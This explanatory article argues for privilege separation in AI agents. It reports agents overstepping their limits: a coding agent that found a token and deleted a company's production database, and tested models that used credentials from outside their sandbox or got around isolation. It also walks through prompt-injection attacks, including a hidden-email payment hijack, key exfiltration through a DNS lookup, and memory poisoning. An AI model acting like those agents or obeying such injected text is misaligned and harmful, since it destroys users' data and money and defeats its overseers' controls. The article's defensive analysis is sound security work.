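# Privilege separation in AI agents that combine language models with conventional software

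## What are privilege separation and a hybrid agent?

Privilege separation is a computer security technique in which a programmer divides a program into isolated parts, gives each part only the permissions it needs, and lets the parts communicate only through a narrow interface. An attacker who takes over one part then gets only that part's permissions. The technique developed in ordinary software, mostly in servers that accept connections from strangers. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out.

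### Privilege and least privilege

A privilege is permission to read a resource or to take an action that has effects outside the program. Reading a company's mail and transferring its money each require a privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses an airline to show why different people need different privileges. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to a manager of the right rank.

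The same paper states the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since an accident or an error can do no more than the privileges allow. There is also a reason that people quote less often. When somebody misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have been responsible, so there is less code to audit. (Confusingly, the paper has another principle with the name "separation of privilege". That one is about locks that need two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box, and has nothing to do with dividing a program.)

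Least privilege offers limited protection when a program's job requires a lot of privilege, because anyone who takes over the program gets all of it. Privilege separation addresses this problem by taking advantage of the fact that most of the program's code usually doesn't need the dangerous permissions, even if some of it does.

### How OpenSSH does it

The standard example of privilege separation is OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to a computer remotely over an encrypted connection. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how they divided it in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). Before the change, a single process handled each connection, and it ran as root, the Unix superuser with access to every other process, for the whole session. It needed root to sign messages with the server's private key and to create terminals for users. But it also interpreted all data from the internet,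 including data from people who had not logged in yet, so one exploitable bug in the code that did this could give a stranger control of the machine.

After the change, each connection has two processes, a child and a monitor. The child handles the network traffic. It runs under a user ID that nothing else uses, and it can access only an empty directory, where it can't create files. The monitor keeps root privileges. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor over a local channel, and the monitor validates the request, carries it out and sends back the result.

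Most of the protection comes from limiting what the child can request. The monitor keeps a table of the requests that are valid at each stage of a login. At first the child may request only the public numbers used in the key exchange and a signature, each once. It may then ask the monitor to look up the user name, and after that to check a password or a key. If a request arrives out of turn, the monitor shuts down. The child also receives only a signature made with the private key, not the key itself, and it learns whether the login succeeded without seeing the password database. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child that has the user's rights and can make only a few privileged requests, such as one to create a terminal.

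Suppose an attacker finds a bug and takes complete control of the first child. She can run any code in it, but she can't read files or interfere with other processes, including the children serving other people's connections. She can still open connections to other machines on the local network, pick up some information about the system, and waste its memory and processor time. She can also send malformed requests to the monitor in case it has a bug too, which is why Provos and colleagues wanted the monitor's interface to be small and carefully audited.

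By their count, which includes third-party libraries, 17,589 lines of code (67.7%) run without privilege and 8,391 (32.3%) run with it. From this they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker control of the machine. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code. Their stronger evidence is a list of five real security holes, three of which attackers could use without logging in. By their analysis, privilege separation contains all five, including some discovered after they implemented it. They had to change only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and add around 3,000, and login time barely rose, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds.

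The privileged third of OpenSSH's code must still be correct. It is part of the trusted computing base, which consists of everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For OpenSSH, that also includes the cryptography and the operating system kernel, whose interface Provos and colleagues assumed to be secure. In 2024, Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* described a flaw that gave attackers full root access without a login in the default configuration. Separation did not contain it because the faulty code ran on the privileged side, as NopSec's *Just in Time Bulletin* explains. An older entry in the project's release notes, reproduced in Xinuos' *openssh 9.9p1a*, describes a weakness between the unprivileged child process and the privileged monitor. A compromised child might have been able to attack the monitor through a memory manager for compressed data, and the developers removed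 the feature.

OpenSSH has also continued to split its server into separate parts. *Splitting sshd*, a developer's message from May 2024, gives the eventual aim as a separate executable for all the privileged code, and OpenSSH's *Release 10.0* moved the login code into a program with its own memory. A more recent release tightened the checks on the data that the separated processes pass to one another. After more than twenty years, the work is still mostly about shrinking the trusted part and checking what passes through the interface.

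### What a hybrid agent consists of

A hybrid agent is a system in which one or more language models choose actions and conventional code carries them out. The term follows Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers that defines AI agents as "hybrid software systems". Such an agent has these parts:

- The model reads the task, makes a plan and picks each step. Some agents use one model for everything, others use several with different roles.
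- Memory holds knowledge and records of earlier actions, for one session or across many.
- Tools are functions that the model can call. Retrieval tools fetch information, and execution tools change something, for instance by sending an email or running a command.
- Controlling code passes text to the model, runs the tools that the model picks and decides when to stop.
- The environment is everything the tools reach: mailboxes, websites, databases, bank accounts.

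Everything in the agent except the models is a conventional component, meaning software whose code fixes its behaviour. The most important difference from older software here is when the workflow is decided. Kim and colleagues point out that programmers largely write a traditional program's workflow in advance, whereas an agent can decide its workflow while it runs, depending on the task and on what it reads.

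An AI office assistant for one employee of a small firm might read her email and the firm's shared files, send replies in her name and pay invoices. In the simplest version, one model has all four abilities throughout a task.

| Ability | What it lets in | What it lets out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read email | Text from anyone who knows the address | Nothing by itself |
| Read shared files | Text from anyone who can edit or upload a file | Nothing by itself |
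| Send replies | Nothing by itself | Anything the model has read, to any address |
| Pay invoices | A confirmation from the bank | Money, to any account |

The employee types a request to pay the print shop's invoice that came this week and let the shop know. One turn of the agent's loop goes like this.

1. The controlling code assembles a single text out of the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the employee's request and a record of what has happened so far.
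2. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, in this case a search of the inbox for the invoice.
3. The controlling code runs the call, using the employee's own access to the mail server.
4. The code adds the result, which is the full text of the print shop's email, to the text from step 1.

Then the loop starts again with the longer text. On the second turn, the model calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number that it found in the email. On the third, it sends the reply. After that, it produces a closing message for the employee instead of a tool call, and the loop ends. In the undivided version, the code runs any well-formed payment call without checking why the model made it.

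### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Step 4 is the weak point because it puts a stranger's words into the same text as the employee's request. Suppose the email also contains a paragraph, in white type on a white background, that tells the assistant to first forward the last ten messages from the firm's bank to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the model complies. Prompt injection is text like this, in material the model reads, that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than the user or developer.

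Kim and colleagues distinguish indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will later look, from direct attacks, in which the attacker controls part of the input that goes straight to the agent. The white paragraph is an indirect attack, which is the more likely danger for an office assistant because the attacker needs only an email address. They also list a less obvious attack, in which the attacker supplies false data that contains no instruction, such as an invoice with the wrong account number. The assistant then carries out the employee's request using the false data.

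Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, give the usual explanation for why a model would follow instructions in an email. Language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives much the same explanation, saying "there is only ever 'next token'" (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*). A token is the small unit of text that a model predicts. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command, but the NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix.

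NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, advises treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem and describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A component is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate privileges induces it to use them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The system's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the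 billing data. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, trace the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some of its permissions came from the user and others were its own, and the access check did not distinguish between them.

The office assistant is in the same position. When the hidden paragraph leads it to request a payment, the bank checks whether the assistant is allowed to pay from this account, and it is. No access control has failed in the ordinary sense, and the log shows an authorised user making an authorised transfer.

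Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket for one object. A user who must give the compiler a ticket for the output file can't give it one for the billing file, because she never had one. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's advice, notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. That seems right about the model itself, which will keep confusing one party's words with another's. It is less clearly true of the conventional code around the model, which can track whose authority is being used, and most designs that separate an agent's privileges focus on that code.

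### Vertical and horizontal separation

A compartment is an isolated part of an agent with its own privileges. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide an agent into compartments. Vertical separation ranks compartments by authority, as an operating system ranks its kernel above user programs. Horizontal separation creates compartments of equal rank that can access different resources, for example one agent per application, each with only that application's tools. OpenSSH uses both, since the monitor has more authority than the child process, while the child processes for different connections have equal rank and can't interfere with each other.

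Vertical separation in the office assistant puts the choice of actions in one part and the reading of strangers' mail in a less privileged part that can't pay or send anything. Many designs use two models for this, one privileged and one quarantined. Horizontal separation puts the mailbox in one compartment and the bank account in another. Instructions hidden in an email could then still cause trouble in the mail compartment, such as replies sent to the wrong people, but they could not directly start a payment.

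Both ways of dividing the agent have drawbacks. The invoice arrives by email, so an amount and an account number have to pass from the mail side to the payment side through an interface that an attacker can try to use. Kim and colleagues report that splitting functions across isolated components makes an agent somewhat less useful, and that finding a good set of least-privilege components remains an open problem.

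### How researchers score a defence

Tests of these designs mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Either number can mislead without the other. For example, an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Weak models can also look safer than they are. Debenedetti and colleagues found that models with low utility often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has worked on them.

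The test that comes up most often is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as counting today's appointments or paying a bill from a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting a security code sent to the attacker or moving as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9), and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at over 900. In each case the benchmark plants the attacker's text where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. The main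 attack in the original study poses as an important message from the user and tells the model to do the attacker's task first, but researchers can substitute their own attacks. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The benchmark reports utility without attacks, utility under attack (which counts a task only if the agent solves it with no harmful side effects) and the attack success rate. The designers chose not to use a language model for scoring, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

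AgentDojo's 2024 scores for particular models are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. *StepGuard* (2026) paired it with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent presumably can't do well there just by ignoring all such instructions. Attack success rates also depend on the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack, and they intended AgentDojo to accept new attacks tailored to each new defence. A low attack success rate with the stock attack is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who has studied it.

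The original study also includes a small test of least privilege without dividing the agent. Before reading any outside material, the model had to pick the tools that the task required, and it lost access to the rest. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this lowered the main attack's success rate from nearly half of cases to 7.5%. It worked because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. It fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. Debenedetti and colleagues add that if an agent keeps its context between tasks, an injection could tell it to wait until a later task brings the right tools. In 17% of their cases, the tools for the legitimate task were also enough for the attack. The same is true of the print shop's invoice, because the office assistant needs the inbox and the payment tool to pay it, and those two tools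 are enough for a thief to steal money.

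## Why does separation matter more when a language model makes the decisions?

Programmers divided OpenSSH because they expected its code to contain bugs. The case for dividing a hybrid agent doesn't need any bugs. It starts from how language models read and what people let them do, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A model receives instructions and data in one stream, so an attacker can take it over with text alone.
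2. No training method yet rules this out.
3. An undivided agent acts as a single principal (the party whose permissions other systems check), and it holds every tool.
4. The model chooses its steps at run time, so the code doesn't show which privileges a task will use.
5. Harm passes between the model and the conventional components in both directions.

If these claims are true, somebody will eventually take control of the model, and the damage will depend on what the agent can do at that moment. Separation reduces that damage, while better training makes takeovers rarer. The claim that training won't prevent every takeover is the most open to doubt, since the newest models resist injection much better than those of a year ago.

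### Text alone can take over a model

An attacker who wanted to break into OpenSSH had to find a mistake in the code, and the developers could fix it once they knew about it. An agent whose code has no mistakes is still open to prompt injection, because the model is designed to read text and act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, compares this with two older problems that engineers did solve. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block it from running as code. Databases accept prepared statements, in which the programmer sets the command first and the user's input only fills in the blanks. Both protections work no matter what the data contain. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives trusted and untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens.

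The controlling code can label which words came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some sources priority over others. But a model follows these labels only because it was trained to, and nobody can list the cases in which it won't. The position paper calls such protection probabilistic at best.

A stricter rule, requiring the model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message, would make many agents useless. Tool descriptions contain instructions, and so do "skills", which are files that teach an agent how to do a particular job. An employee who asks her assistant to follow the maker's guide to install a program wants it to obey a stranger's web page, within limits. Browsers have a similar problem with scripts from other sites, so they run those scripts with restricted permissions. The paper recommends that agents likewise limit the authority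 of new instructions without forbidding them. It also notes that an agent usually has much less reliable information than a browser about where an instruction came from.

### How model-level defences do against a determined attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user himself tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. Most had originally come with attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then used attacks that adapt to the defence and keep trying. Against most of the 12, these succeeded more than 90% of the time. For the injection defences, the results include:

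| Kind of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Training on sample attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden second run of the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

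The two prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a thief who emails an office assistant may not have. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them a lot of computing power, and those attacking detectors could see the detector's confidence score after each try, while a thief might get no feedback. But the human contestants often had little information or feedback, and their attacks still succeeded.

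The study also leaves open the possibility that training could still work. In earlier research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training that searched for the strongest attack at every step produced meaningful robustness, at least against the kinds of attack it had searched for. All 12 defences in the study work on the model or the text around it, and none divides the agent's privileges. The results are a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but the study didn't test whether separation would have held up better against the same attackers.

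### Will better-trained models make separation unnecessary?

The best argument against separation is that newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, though Anthropic also found the newer model more likely than earlier ones to follow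 some malicious instructions. If this trend continues, the extra work and lost utility of a divided agent may become hard to justify.

Separation may not be worthwhile for some agents. An assistant that reads a few trusted colleagues' mail and only shows drafts to its owner has little to gain from it. But for an agent that handles money or secrets, the low rates are weaker evidence against separation than they seem.

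Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 also reached zero across 129 browser environments, with Anthropic's safeguards on and extended reasoning off, but 5.5% of attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. Nasr and colleagues note that a test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is robust.

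The success rate of attacks also depends on the safeguards around the model and the setting in which it runs. With extended reasoning on, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Most of that protection came from the safeguards rather than the model's own training, so a company that uses the same model in its own software may not get it. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

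Protection also depends on which model a firm uses. In the comparison that Schneier quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, the latter being ten times the rate for Opus 5. The figures for competitors come from Anthropic's own card, and they are hard to check against OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5, which covers only known attacks on connectors (links to outside services). A firm that switches models to save money could lose most of its protection without changing any code, whereas limits that conventional code enforces stay in place when the model changes.

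### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose an agent reads 200 documents, and each one has a 0.5% chance of hijacking it. If the documents are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

With a 0.2% chance per document, the one-attempt rate for Opus 5, it is still about 33%.

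The chance of a hijack depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is that one document's success or failure doesn't change the chance that the next one succeeds. Suppose instead that all 200 documents are copies of one email and the model always responds to it in the same way. Then either every copy succeeds or none does, and the chance of a hijack is only 0.5%. The average number of hijacks is one in both cases (200 × 0.005), but with identical copies they all happen together on rare days. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. If the documents were so different that no two ever succeeded together, the chance of at least one hijack would be 100%.

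The published rates allow a rough check, because some tests give results for both one attempt and many. The figures for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows the rate expected over many attempts, calculated from the one-attempt rate, if each attempt were independent.

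| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

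Assuming independence overstates the risk in every row, and by more as the number of attempts grows. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. The two hundred unrelated documents in the example may be closer to independent than repeated attempts at one scenario, so the true figure could be anywhere from somewhat to well below 63%.

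More importantly, most documents aren't attacks, and the developers' rates give only the chance that an attack works. If one document in a hundred carries an attack and 0.5% of attacks succeed, each document has a 0.005% chance of carrying a successful attack, and the chance of at least one in 200 documents is only about 1%. But for a firm with a hundred such assistants, each reading 200 documents a day, the daily chance of at least one successful attack is back to 63% under the same independence assumption.

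Attackers can also rerun or adjust a failed attack with little effort, whereas a defence can fail by missing a single attack, as Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) note in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. The effects of a successful attack may also last beyond the task. In one attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes, text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

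### One principal with every tool

An attacker who hijacks an undivided agent at any step gains access to all its tools. The office assistant can pay invoices even while it is reading a newsletter, and the bank will treat any payment it makes as authorised.

Tools are also more dangerous together than alone. An assistant can leak private mail by itself only if it can both read the mail and send messages. If it can do both, an attacker needs only one successful injection to make it send the firm's correspondence anywhere. Adding a single harmless-looking tool can therefore make all the others more dangerous.

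This part of the argument describes the simplest agents, and developers can improve on these without a full redesign. One method from AgentDojo makes the model give up unneeded tools before it reads any outside data. This is a crude form of separation, since the agent has different privileges at different times. Many products also ask a human to approve risky actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may not understand the requests they approve, and that whoever sets up the policy may make it too permissive.

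### Steps that nobody wrote down in advance

OpenSSH's monitor can keep a table of valid requests because its programmers knew the stages of a login when they wrote the code. Phone apps are slightly less constrained, but an Android developer still builds an app for a fixed set of jobs and can list the permissions those jobs need when the user installs it.

Nobody can write such a list in advance for a general-purpose agent. The user describes a task in ordinary language and may change it halfway through, and the model works out the steps from what it finds. The agent's code shows which tools exist but not which ones a future request will need. The position paper concludes that the system has to predict which permissions an agent needs from the wording of the task and adjust them as the work goes on. It describes reliably translating that wording into an enforceable policy as an open research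 problem.

A developer who can't predict a language model's steps will be tempted to grant the agent every permission that might be useful, which makes separation more valuable. The unpredictability also makes separation harder, because the developer doesn't know where to divide the agent. But many real agents do narrow work. A program that only sorts incoming invoices never needs to send email, so its developer can remove that ability before it reads any documents.

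### Harm in both directions

Guo and colleagues sort the new risks of hybrid systems into two groups. The first consists of weaknesses in the models themselves, such as jailbreaks, data leaks and backdoors planted during training. The second comes from combining models with ordinary software, where attacks can pass from the model to the software or from the software to the model.

An attack can pass from the conventional components to the model even when those components work correctly. For example, a mail tool that delivers an email with hidden instructions has done what its code specifies. The typical attack of this kind is indirect prompt injection, which Guo and colleagues considered the predominant risk when they wrote.

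An attack can also reach conventional components through the model. For example, an agent might answer questions about a database by having a model write code, which an interpreter then runs. The database has proper access control, but an attacker asks a question that leads the model to write code that bypasses it, and the interpreter runs that code. In another example, a customer service chatbot's output could lead to a refund that the company doesn't owe.

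The interpreter and the database must treat the model's output as untrusted even if no injection has occurred, so inspecting only the model's input is not enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as a potential attacker of whatever enforces the rules, just as an operating system must handle any request from a hostile program. It cites a case from OpenAI's internal evaluations in which agents with reduced safeguards used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separation also relies on trusted code, and a bug in that code can undo it.

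Guo and colleagues found that most existing defences protected the model, and only a few early ones protected the whole system. They called on researchers to adapt older protections such as privilege isolation to hybrid systems, and to add new ones such as tool permission controls and specialised sandboxes (restricted environments for running code), but gave no design for doing so. They listed privilege separation among the techniques that offer strong guarantees against specific kinds of vulnerability, but those guarantees come from ordinary software, where the programmer can specify exactly what each part should do. Nobody can specify a language model's behaviour that exactly, so in an agent the conventional components have to enforce the separation.

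### An injection that leaked a developer's keys

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can read files and run commands on the user's machine. The attacker hides instructions in a code file. When the agent reads the file, it follows the instructions by opening another file that contains secret keys and running a network diagnostic command on an internet address that includes those keys. To run the command, the computer first has to look up the address, and this lookup sends the keys to the attacker's server.

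Anthropic had designed Claude Code to ask the user's permission before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. But the diagnostic command was on the list of commands Claude Code could run without asking, presumably because it looked harmless.

The most useful privilege to withhold here was the ability to contact arbitrary machines on the network. The agent would still have read the keys, but they would have stayed on the developer's computer. Denying the agent access to the keys file would have protected the keys, but the attacker could still have asked for the source code. Neither restriction would have stopped the injection, and a hijacked agent could still have damaged the files it had permission to edit.

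### A deleted database and no attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account by Crane, the company's founder. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, which took nine seconds.

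The agent's prompt contained rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it, but the incident does show that the rules didn't prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that his customers had lost recent reservations. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered the whole database. Crane also says that Railway's tokens can't have limited permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating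 a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway now lets users undo such deletions for 48 hours.

Better models may make this kind of accident less common. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could not be solved from inside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

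In the PocketOS case, the agent should not have had permission to delete production data. Crane had created the token only to add and remove domain names, so a token limited to those actions would have been enough, and Railway would have refused the agent's request. A token limited to staging would also have protected the production database. But the domain names probably belonged to the live service, in which case Crane would have needed a token for production. That token might still have allowed the deletion, because the narrower project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not what it can do there. The other option was to keep the agent from reading the file that contained the token, since it was working on staging and didn't need a credential for anything else.

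## How can planning be kept apart from reading untrusted material?

An attacker can take over the office assistant because the model that chooses its actions also reads strangers' emails. One way to prevent this is to give the two jobs to different models, so that the model with the tools never sees the emails. Willison (2023) proposed the best-known design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He called it "pretty bad", but several stricter designs have since built on it.

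### Two models with ordinary code between them

The privileged model receives the user's request, chooses the actions and can use tools. The quarantined model reads anything that an outsider may have written. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that it could act against the user at any moment. The controlling code between them runs the tools, calls both models and stores all the untrusted text.

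The controlling code must never show the privileged model any free text that the quarantined model writes. Instead, the privileged model works with opaque variables, which are names for pieces of text that it can't read. For example, it can decide what to do with the text called $INVOICE without reading it.

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to summarise the latest invoice and send it to Dana, a colleague in the firm's address book.

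1. The controlling code passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest invoice and names it $INVOICE.
3. The code fetches the email, stores its text under that name, and tells the privileged model only that the step is finished.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $INVOICE.
5. The code puts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $SUMMARY.
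6. The privileged model asks for an email to Dana with $SUMMARY as the body.
7. The code looks up Dana's address, replaces the name $SUMMARY with the text, and sends the email.

If the invoice contains the hidden paragraph about forwarding the bank's messages, only the quarantined model reads it, in step 5. That model may well follow the paragraph's instructions, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The privileged model makes the same request to email Dana either way.

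Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing text back. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", the code can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on. Later designs also allow numbers and other restricted types of message.

Even when the design works as intended, Dana still reads the summary, and an attacker can use it to deceive her. Willison gives the example of an injection that makes an assistant encode private text as gibberish and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The quarantined model can also leak any private material that the code puts in the same prompt as untrusted text, so the code shouldn't give it a stranger's email together with the bank's messages. Willison worried most about complexity, because developers keep adding features, and any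 one of them could remove the protection by accidentally showing untrusted text to the privileged model, for example in an error message.

### The values that an attacker can still choose

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions, but not the values used in them. Suppose the employee adds that Dana's address is on the invoice. The privileged model now plans to fetch the invoice, have the quarantined model find Dana's address in it, and send the summary to $ADDRESS. An attacker who wrote the invoice can list their own address as Dana's, or hide an instruction that makes the quarantined model return it. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the summary to the attacker. Checking that $ADDRESS is a well-formed email address doesn't help, because the attacker's address would pass.

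Payments have the same problem. This design does not stop an agent from paying an invoice with a thief's account number, because the plan is to read the number and pay, just as it would be for a genuine invoice.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can therefore choose what the assistant sends and where. In his discussion of the paper, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison says the flaw was new to him.

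### How CaMeL checks the values

The same paper presents a system called CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python before any tool runs. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code and not a model, then runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

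Each value carries capabilities, which here means labels for where the value came from and who may read it. (Hardy used the same word for an unforgeable ticket, which is a different thing.) For the request in which Dana's address is on the invoice, the program and its labels could look like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
# from: outside sender         may read: staff

summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this invoice", invoice)
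# from: outside sender         may read: staff

address = ask_quarantined("Find Dana's address", invoice,
                          format=EmailAddress)
# from: outside sender         may read: staff

subject = "Latest invoice"
# from: employee's request     may read: anyone

send_email(to=address, subject=subject, body=summary)
# policy: the address must come from a trusted source,
#         and its owner must be allowed to read the body
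```

The summary and the address inherit the invoice's labels because the quarantined model produced both from it. An ordinary Python interpreter doesn't record where values came from, so the developers built one that does. When this interpreter reaches the last call, the label shows that the address came from an outsider, and the policy doesn't allow the email. The system can then refuse to send it or ask the employee. If the program had taken Dana's address from the firm's address book, the address would have a trusted source and Dana would count as staff, so the system would send the email without asking.

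The interpreter does not have to detect whether the invoice contains an attack. It handles honest and malicious invoices the same way because both come from outside.

Policy checks work well for addresses and less well for amounts. A policy can compare an account number with a list of suppliers that the firm already pays. But the amount on an invoice always comes from the outsider, so a policy that rejects untrusted amounts would reject every invoice. The employee could be asked to approve each amount, but she may soon approve everything without looking. A spending limit for each supplier would cap the loss without preventing it.

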